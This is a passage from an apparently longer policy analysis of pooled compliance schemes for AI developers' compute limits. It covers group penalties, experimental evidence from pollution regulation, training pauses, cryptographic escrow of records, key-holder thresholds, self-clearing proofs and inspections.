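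| | Knew earnings and group size | Knew group size only | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for groups with equal members (target 150) | 158 | 175 | 151 |
| Total for groups with unequal members (target 150) | 170 | 175 | 197 |
| Choice of a large member (best choice 50) | 35 | 41 | 42 |
| Choice of a small member (best choice 0) | 22 | 18 | 31 |

All the groups came fairly close to the target, considering that their totals could have reached 600. But in the unequal groups, the large members polluted less than was best for them and the small members polluted more. Nobody could pick a number below zero, so a small member's mistakes could only push the total up. The large members in effect paid for those mistakes, earning about 7 Canadian dollars on average even with full information, while the small members earned about 14. With no information, large members were bankrupt for 40 of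 their 225 turns.

Only three groups took part in each version, and the participants with full information attended a different university, so small differences between the columns don't mean much. Still, this experiment is probably the closest to a pool of AI developers, which are very unequal in size and can't see one another's figures. It suggests that a penalty on the total can control the total reasonably well, but not that it would keep each developer under an individual limit of 30.

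Spraggon (2002) analyzed individual choices in such experiments and found that about two-thirds of participants behaved as though they were maximizing their own earnings. Another 28 percent seemed to want something else, and 6 percent chose at random. A company with a finance department should be better at the arithmetic than a student in a laboratory, but it may also want something other than this quarter's earnings.

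Fixed penalties have a weaker record. Camacho and Requate compared three schemes in *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy* (2004). The first fined everybody when the group missed its target, the second fined one member picked at random, and the third worked like Segerson's charge per unit. Neither fine produced the cooperation it could in theory, and experienced participants cooperated even less than newcomers. According to Pushkarskaya (2006), in *Nonpoint Pollution Control Schemes*, up to 35 percent of newcomers and up to 50 percent of experienced participants made no cuts at all under the fines, compared with fewer than 10 percent under the charge per unit.

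Some results for fines are better. In *Collective versus Random Fining*, Alpizar Rodriguez, Requate and Schram (2004) tested both kinds on managers of Costa Rican coffee mills and on students. The groups reached the efficient outcome in most cases, though less often than the theory predicted.

*Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance* (Vossler, Poe and colleagues, 2006) found that fixed fines work better when participants can talk. That makes sense, because the main problem with a fixed fine is guessing what the others will do. But when charges per unit came with payments for staying below the target, communication led people to cut too much. In Spraggon's experiment, for example, every unit below the target earned each of the six members 0.3, or 1.8 in total, so a group that could agree on a plan would have done best by cutting pollution to zero. *Experiments on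 Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (Suter, Vossler and colleagues, 2008) likewise found pollution near the ideal level when participants couldn't talk and well below it when they could.

A government that wants AI to slow down might accept developers colluding to use too little compute, but it would not want to pay them for it. It could avoid this by charging them when their total compute exceeds a target and paying nothing when it falls short. *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* (Segerson 2022), a review of the field, explains that under such a charge, the members gain nothing by colluding if the target is set at the right level, because a group that meets the target owes nothing.

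### Rivals who would rather be ahead

Pushkarskaya hypothesized that some participants refused to cut because they cared about doing better than the rest of the group. Participants who don't cut can get ahead by saving money, even if they trigger a fine, because everybody pays the same fine. Pushkarskaya proposed an experiment to test this hypothesis.

A group penalty on AI developers would not deter one that cares mainly about its lead over its rivals. In the example where each developer pays for the whole excess, A gains $30 million from its extra units and pays $50 million, so it loses $20 million. Each rival loses $50 million, which leaves A $30 million better off relative to each of them, and A also has the extra compute. Raising the penalty to $500 million wouldn't change A's relative gain, because the rivals would have to pay the $500 million too.

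Spraggon warned in the 2007 paper that firms might use such schemes to impose heavy costs on competitors that were complying. The risk is greatest when members differ in what they can afford, since a large technology company might survive a charge that would ruin a start-up in the same pool. A fine on A alone doesn't have this problem, because paying it would put A behind its rivals.

### Is it fair, and could the developers police one another?

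The obvious objection to group penalties is that they punish developers that have done nothing wrong. If a unit of compute is worth $3 million, the 5 units E uses are worth $15 million a quarter, yet E would have to pay $50 million because A used 10 units too many. E couldn't have prevented this and might not have known about it. Segerson conceded in 1985 that a scheme with only penalties can't compensate the "good" polluters.

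If the charge deters every developer, the group stays at its limit and nobody pays the $50 million. But this requires all five developers and the auditors to calculate correctly. If the auditors overcounted a true total of 100 by 6 percent, each developer would owe $30 million although nobody had done anything wrong.

E could also leave the pool. Segerson noted that a farmer can't refuse the charge but can give up farming. A developer can leave a voluntary pool much more easily, and the small, careful developers would have the most reason to do so. A government could make membership compulsory, but a treaty body couldn't compel a country to stay.

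Defenders of collective sanctions usually reply that group members can police one another. Neighbors and colleagues often know who is cheating long before a regulator does, and they can pressure the cheat in ways a regulator can't. A group penalty gives them a reason to do so. On this view, it is fair to hold E partly responsible because E can do something about A.

Segerson's review partly supports this argument. When managers of a North Pacific fishery gave catch limits to cooperatives instead of setting one limit for the whole fleet, vessel owners had stronger incentives to manage their catch carefully. Payments to villages for protecting forests work better where local leadership is strong. But members of a fishing cooperative can watch one another's boats. Segerson finds that when regulators threaten a whole industry, coordination is less likely unless a strong trade group can monitor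 and punish its members. There is also evidence that some firms free-ride.

AI developers in a pool would find it harder to police one another than companies in most industries do, because the pool is meant to stop them from seeing one another's figures. Developer B may have a good estimate of developer A's compute, but A could deny it and B would have no proof. B also has few ways to put pressure on A. It could refuse to rent chips to A or try to have A expelled from the pool, but doing either together with the other developers would invite an antitrust case.

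A group penalty may make developers less willing to expose each other's violations. Under named fines, B would welcome it if A's auditor found 10 hidden units. But if a group penalty would cost B $50 million for those units, B is better off if nobody finds them. If an engineer who knew about the units moved from A to B, both companies would want the engineer to stay quiet. All five developers would want lenient auditors for themselves and for each other.

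The companies could police one another without seeing any figures by agreeing on how each must behave. Before joining, B could insist that A keep tamper-proof logs, accept an auditor that all five had approved and protect employees who report violations. They could also let that auditor warn A privately when it was close to its limit. These precautions would help, but somebody who sees A's figures would then do most of the policing, and that person could just as well report A to the verifier by name.

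Group penalties look more reasonable when many members are breaking the rule. *Deterrence vs. efficiency to regulate nonpoint source pollution* concludes that fining everyone deters people more than fining one member at random, and that it is the better choice in this case. If four of the five developers had broken the rule, a penalty on all five would punish only one innocent company. The verifier would need a count of the violators to know this.

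### Limits and pauses that don't need a culprit

A group result is much more useful when no one has to be found at fault. A government might want to know how fast the industry's compute is growing so that it can plan power supplies or judge how soon it needs new safety rules, and for that it doesn't matter whether the growth came from A or C. Developers also have less reason to falsify their figures if the total carries no penalty. If the government also used the total to impose fines, every developer would have a reason to underreport, and the estimate of the trend might be poor as well.

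A government could also use the total to decide when to regulate. It might announce that it will leave the developers alone as long as their total stays below 150 units, and otherwise require a license for every large training run. Segerson and Wu (2006) analyzed this kind of threat for water pollution, where the regulator imposes a group tax only if voluntary efforts fail. The theory also works if the threat is to withdraw subsidies. *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* (Suter, Segerson and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments in which the results depended heavily on how severe the threatened tax was and whether the participants could talk to one another.

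Threatening to license every developer doesn't stop free-riding. Segerson's review describes a model in which some firms do all the work needed to avoid regulation while the others do nothing. But licensing everyone isn't unfair in the way that a $50 million fine is, because the government could reasonably decide that an industry above a certain size needs licenses, no matter which firms caused the growth.

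The same goes for a pause. Suppose the developers agree that if their total exceeds 150 units, they will all stop training new models for three months while outsiders test the existing ones. They might agree to this because they think the dangers grow with the industry's compute. The pause would then be a precaution, and no one would have to show that any developer had misbehaved.

Fisheries have long used this sort of rule. Once a fleet has caught its limit, managers typically close the fishery for the rest of the season, regardless of who caught the most. The Hawaiian swordfish fleet has had a shared limit on its accidental catch of sea turtles, with every vessel automatically included in the group. But the prospect of a closure can make captains race to catch as much as they can, because a captain who holds back leaves more fish for the others and still has to stop when the fleet reaches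 the limit.

AI developers might race in the same way. As the total approached 150, each would want to finish its biggest training run before the pause began. A developer that had just finished might even welcome the pause, because it would hold up rivals still halfway through. That developer could trigger the pause by using a few more units. Making the pause longer by, say, one week for every 5 units over 150 would at least give developers a reason not to go far over the limit. The laboratory results for charges per unit suggest that this would work better than a fixed three-month pause.

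Quarterly reporting would also be too slow. If the group's compute grew by 40 percent a quarter, the total could be 140 units in one report and 196 in the next, so it would be far past 150 before anybody knew. Monthly totals would reduce the typical jump to about 12 percent but give rivals three times as many numbers to study.

A total is especially useful for checking whether developers are keeping to a pause. Under an ordinary limit, the others' unused allowances can hide A's excess. During a complete halt to training, nobody has an allowance, so total training compute should be zero. If it is, all five developers have kept their promise, as long as their entries are true. If it is 4 units, at least one developer is still training a model or has put a job in the wrong category, and the others will want to know which one before they agree to continue the pause.

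## Can the offender be found after a pooled alarm?

When the group answers "yes" to "Did anyone use more than 30 units?", A and its auditor know that A did, but the verifier doesn't. The verifier could identify A by opening records that the developers sealed beforehand, by repeating the question for smaller groups, by letting the innocent developers clear themselves, or by inspecting all five developers.

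### Sealed records

In an escrow, an intermediary holds something and hands it over only under conditions agreed in advance. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes an addiction clinic in Denver where patients could deposit evidence against themselves. A doctor, for example, could leave a letter to the state medical board confessing that he had used cocaine. The clinic would send it only if a random test showed that he had used cocaine again.

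AI developers could deposit their compute figures on similar terms. Every quarter, the procedure would have four steps:

1. An auditor checks the developer's compute and signs a commitment to the figure.
2. The developer encrypts the figure and divides the key among several key-holders.
3. The developer proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted figure matches the signed commitment. Otherwise A could deposit a false 10 or an empty file.
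4. The group computes its yes-or-no answer. After a "no", the key-holders delete their parts of the key. After a "yes", an agreed number of them combine their parts and decrypt the records, which is the opening.

The agreed number of key-holders should be smaller than the total, so that one crashed computer can't prevent an opening. For example, if the key is the number 52, the developer can pick a random slope, say 7, and draw a straight line that starts at 52 and rises by 7 at each step. The developer then gives the first key-holder the height after one step (59), the second the height after two (66) and the third the height after three (73). Any two of them can draw the line and follow it back to 52. One alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could start anywhere. To require three key-holders, the developers can use a curve that takes three points to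 determine.

The best-known escrow proposal for treaties has no key-holders. Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed it to help talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons (*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, 2019). The United States had asked for a full list of sites at the start, which North Korea could see as a target list. Under the proposal, North Korea would instead publish a short code that commits it to the whole list, then reveal the sites one by one as the talks progressed.

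The scheme divides the map of North Korea into 151,200 points. For each point, North Korea seals either a description of the site there or a statement that there is none. Software combines the sealed entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single code is left. To reveal one site, North Korea supplies its description and the few intermediate codes needed to recompute the final one. Nobody learns anything about the other sites. If the United States suspects a place that North Korea hasn't revealed, North Korea can prove whether it declared a site there. If it didn't, a special inspection follows.

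AI developers could commit to lists of their data centers in this way, which would help with undeclared buildings. But only the country that made the declaration can open it. If only A could open its compute record, it could refuse, and the commitment would only stop it from rewriting the record later. Someone else must hold the keys for the record to be opened against A's will.

Philippe and colleagues also seal each site's record in layers, which is worth copying because it lets a country reveal what kind of site it is without revealing how many warheads the site holds. A compute record could have an outer layer that shows only whether the developer crossed the line, and an inner layer with the figure. After an alarm, the key-holders would open the outer layers of all five records and the inner layer of A's. B, C, D and E would reveal only that they had stayed under 30 units, which everybody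 would have learned anyway if the answer had been "no". Opening every layer would also reveal the figures of these four compliant developers because A broke the agreement.

### Who holds the keys?

Suppose there are five key-holders, two chosen by the American government, two by the Chinese government and one by Switzerland. The developers have to decide how many of them an opening requires:

| Key-holders needed | Who could open records without a good reason | Who could block a justified opening |
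|---|---|---|
| 2 | Either government alone | Both governments together |
| 3 | Either government with Switzerland | Either government with Switzerland |
| 4 | Nobody, unless both governments supply a key-holder | Either government alone |
| 5 | Nobody, unless all three countries agree | Any country alone |

If opening Chinese records requires a Chinese key-holder, China can block every opening, including one that would expose a Chinese offender. If it doesn't, others can open Chinese developers' records without China's consent. The same is true for the United States, so no number of key-holders in the table gives either government everything it would want. Requiring three is probably the best compromise, but both governments would have to trust the Swiss.

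*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for treaty verification in general. The choice of who verifies affects the political prospects and the security risks, and negotiators have to weigh these against each country's need for justified confidence that the others are complying. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, deal with this by putting the United States and China on an executive council that governs the agreement, while supporting each country's own efforts to check on the other. Under an arrangement like that, if China blocked an opening, American officials would still know that the group had answered "yes" and that China had refused to let anyone look further, and they could start their own investigation.

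China might say that it was protecting a compliant developer's secrets. That excuse would be reasonable if an opening revealed every developer's figures, but weak if it revealed only whether each developer was within the limit.

The developers could also do without key-holders by programming the secure computation to print the name of any developer that crossed the limit. Nobody could then block an opening after seeing the answer, or order one without an alarm. But nobody could stop a mistake from becoming public. *Smart treaties* (2025), a study of treaties written as software, argues that automated enforcement is hardly possible and that a trusted third party has to arbitrate. People would still have to decide, for example, whether developer A's 40 units included 15 that it had rented to somebody else.

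### Repeating the question for smaller groups

If A is the only offender, the verifier can find it with three more yes-or-no questions. It begins by asking whether A, B or C crossed the line, and the answer determines what it asks next:

| Offender | Did A, B or C cross? | Next question | Last question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | A or B? Yes | A? Yes |
| B | Yes | A or B? Yes | A? No |
| C | Yes | A or B? No | Not needed |
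| D | No | D? Yes | Not needed |
| E | No | D? No | Not needed |

Two questions wouldn't always be enough, because they have only four possible combinations of answers and there are five suspects.

The verifier can often find the culprit faster if it already suspects somebody. With the suspicions used earlier, A is 84 percent likely to be the culprit if there is only one, so the verifier should ask about A first. If the answer is "no", it can ask about B and C together and then about a single developer, so it still needs at most three questions.

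If there are several offenders, the verifier can still find one of them with the same three questions, but it can't clear the rest. If A and D both crossed, the verifier hears "yes" three times, identifies A and never asks about D. To be sure of finding every offender, it may need five questions, as many as asking about each developer separately, because there are 31 possible combinations of offenders among five developers and four yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 16.

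All of this requires A to use the same signed answer every time. Otherwise A could say "yes" in the full group and "no" in the smaller ones. The answers would then contradict each other, and everybody would know that someone had lied, but not who.

If the servers keep their shares of the developers' answers, their operators can run the extra questions without asking the developers again, so A can't escape by disconnecting after the alarm. But the operators could just as easily run a question about A alone in a quarter with no alarm, and A might never find out. They therefore have the same power as key-holders, and the agreement should restrict them in the same way.

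Answers about small groups also reveal information about individual developers. If the joint answer for A and B is "yes", an innocent B knows that A did it. The last question covers only one developer, so its answer is a named claim about that developer. Asking for subgroup totals instead would be worse, because B could work out A's exact figure.

Totals work better during a complete pause in training. If the five developers together report 4 units of training compute when they should report none, the verifier can ask for the total for developers A, B and C, and then for smaller groups. Every compliant developer reports zero, so these totals show only how much the offenders used.

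### When innocent developers clear themselves

B can prove in zero knowledge, without waiting for the verifier, that the figure in its signed commitment is under 30. The proof doesn't reveal that the figure is 25. If C, D and E do the same, A is the only possible offender left.

The pressure on developers to clear themselves grows with each one that does. In the earlier case, a "yes" raised outsiders' suspicion of each of the five developers from 10 percent to 24 percent. When one developer clears itself, the chance for each of the other four rises to 29 percent. It rises to 37 percent when three are left, 53 percent when two are left and 100 percent for the last one. These figures don't include any added suspicion from a developer's silence.

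Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, offers a theory of why sellers who can't lie should disclose the quality of their goods. He gives the example of a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes, but what he says must be true. If he says there are at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume that the box is empty. A seller who understands this will reveal the true number, whatever it is. Economists call this unravelling, since the sellers with the best goods disclose first and each disclosure makes buyers think less of those who are still silent.

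Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes any missing fact is very unfavorable, so the salesman discloses everything. The proof assumes that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back.

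The developers come close to meeting these conditions. The auditor's signature and the proof prevent lying. Everybody knows that each developer has a signed answer, so A can't pretend that it has nothing to disclose. The alarm has also established that at least one developer is guilty. Buyers in the theory have no such knowledge about the sellers.

Unravelling is less reliable when people have to work out for themselves what silence means. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested unravelling on 324 people. One player received a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or kept quiet, and another player guessed it. High guesses earned the first player more money, while accurate guesses earned the second more. In theory, everyone with a 2 or higher should reveal it. About 95 percent of players with a 4 or 5 did, but most of those with a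 2 kept quiet. Silence earned them more because the guessers weren't suspicious enough and guessed too high. Play eventually matched the theory only in the version where players swapped roles and learned the true number after every round. A regulator should be better at interpreting silence than these players were, but it won't get much practice if alarms are rare.

A developer may also have a good reason to stay silent. Jin and colleagues mention earlier research on companies that withhold good news because disclosing it would make their silence harder to explain when the news is bad. B might refuse to clear itself for this reason. If A and B are both silent, outsiders can conclude only that at least one of them crossed the line. A government could also forbid its developers to answer. If D and E always stayed silent on Beijing's orders, their silence after an alarm would not indicate whether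 either had crossed the line.

The developers could agree in advance that nobody will clear itself. That would suit A, but B would have little reason to keep the agreement once its customers began asking questions, and even less if a group penalty was coming. The cryptography can't stop B from clearing itself, since B's auditor can always write a letter saying that B used less than 30 units. After an alarm, the guilty member therefore stays anonymous only as long as the innocent members choose not to clear themselves.

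*Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes how a country could demonstrate that it is keeping a promise to limit its missiles, by periodically showing that some of its silos are empty. The country declares its silos in encrypted form, a public random number generator helps choose which ones it must show, and satellites look at them. If the country chose the silos itself, it would show only ones it knew to be empty. An AI developer that offers its own records as evidence should likewise have the data centers that outsiders examine chosen at random.

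*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes commitments and zero-knowledge proofs that would let a country show it was within a treaty's limits while keeping the details of its warheads secret. B's proof that it used less than 30 units would be much simpler.

### Inspecting everyone

Inspectors can look for the offender without this cryptography. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centers can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. After an alarm, the developers would have to preserve their logs. Inspectors would then visit all five companies on the same day, since a developer inspected last would otherwise have weeks to hide evidence. They would compare the logs with the machines and tell the verifier only whether each developer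 had exceeded the threshold.

Inspection is the slowest and most intrusive way to find A, but it can catch mistakes that the other methods repeat. An opening, a smaller group's answer and B's proof of innocence all rely on what the auditors signed. If A's auditor made an arithmetic error, all three would point to A, but an inspector could find the error. An inspector might also find that B had a second data center that its auditor never saw, even though B had cleared itself with a valid proof.

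Inspectors need to know where to look. Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that would give inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips and ban clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. An inspector who found a larger unregistered cluster would have found a violation, whatever the chips had been doing. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet, and a voluntary pool of five companies would have nothing like these powers.

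Employees could help identify the offender. Ayres and Unkovic propose an escrow for accusations, in which an intermediary passes on a complaint only when a second person has accused the same offender. They designed it mainly for sexual harassment, where victims are often afraid to come forward alone, but suggest it for corporate whistle-blowers too. In a simulation based on informal guesses, the escrow raised a harassing professor's chance of being investigated from 27 to 31 percent. About three-quarters of the deposited complaints were never passed on. If the intermediary waited for three complaints, that share would rise to 97 percent.

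A pooled alarm could reduce that problem. Suppose one engineer at A has deposited a statement that the company is hiding compute. By itself, the statement might be motivated by a grudge. Once the group has answered "yes", the intermediary has some independent evidence that the engineer is right, and the agreement could let it release a single complaint. A malicious engineer could still send inspectors to the wrong company, but the inspectors were going to visit all five companies anyway.

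### Does the threat of an opening deter?

A pooled claim does little to deter a developer that expects to stay anonymous. If developers know that an alarm will lead to the offender's name, the verifier can fine that developer alone, and the pooled claim regains much of the deterrent effect of a named claim.

How much deterrence returns depends on how likely the records are to be opened. In the earlier example, 10 extra units were worth $30 million to A, and a fine on A alone was $50 million. A will be deterred if the expected fine is more than $30 million, so the chance of paying it must be above 60 percent. Suppose auditors catch nine excesses out of ten and the key-holders open the records after four alarms out of five. The chance is then 72 percent and the expected fine is $36 million, which is enough. If a government blocks openings so that the records are opened after only half of alarms,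 the chance falls to 45 percent and the expected fine to $22.5 million, and A goes ahead. The verifier could make up for this by raising the fine to $100 million. Innocent developers would have much less reason to object to this than to a group penalty, because they wouldn't pay it.

With the 1 percent error rate used earlier, though, a group of five that never breaks the agreement will still have a false alarm about once every five years. If real offenses are just as rare, about half of the developers named will be innocent. A second auditor with the same error rate, making mistakes unrelated to the first one's, would cut that share to about 1 percent. The key-holders should therefore give the name to the verifier in confidence, and the verifier should publish it only after a second audit and a reply from the developer.

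Someone may also want the records opened when there has been no alarm. An intelligence agency would want to know how much compute a rival country has, and a court might want the figures for an unrelated lawsuit. Ayres and Unkovic note that escrows in practice usually try to leave the intermediary no discretion, which makes it easier to refuse such requests. Deleting the keys after every quarter without an alarm protects the records better, because a court can't order key-holders to use keys they no longer have. But deletion would also protect A if a whistle-blower came forward a year later. The auditor's signed commitment would survive, and could at least show whether any records A then produced were the originals.

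A participant could also cause an alarm on purpose. E, with its 5 units, might get its auditor to sign a false "yes" so that the key-holders open everyone's records. Ayres and Unkovic worry about the same trick, where someone files a fabricated complaint to find out whether others have complained. Opening the outer layers first would prevent this, because E would learn only that the others had stayed under the line, and it would have identified itself as the offender.

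A credible opening rule gives A a strong reason to leave before the computation. By the last week of the quarter, A knows it has used 40 units and can withdraw. People would be suspicious, but A could say it was worried about its trade secrets, as an honest developer might.

The agreement can deal with this by fixing the date for leaving. A developer that wanted to leave would have to give notice before a quarter began and would remain bound until that quarter's answer was released. A developer that disappeared in the meantime would count as a "yes". A could still give notice and exceed the limit once it was free, but the others would know in advance that A would no longer be bound, and could decide whether to keep to the limit themselves. A private pool can do little more than that, but governments could penalize leaving. Scher and colleagues would use export controls on chips and economic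 sanctions against countries that stay outside their agreement.
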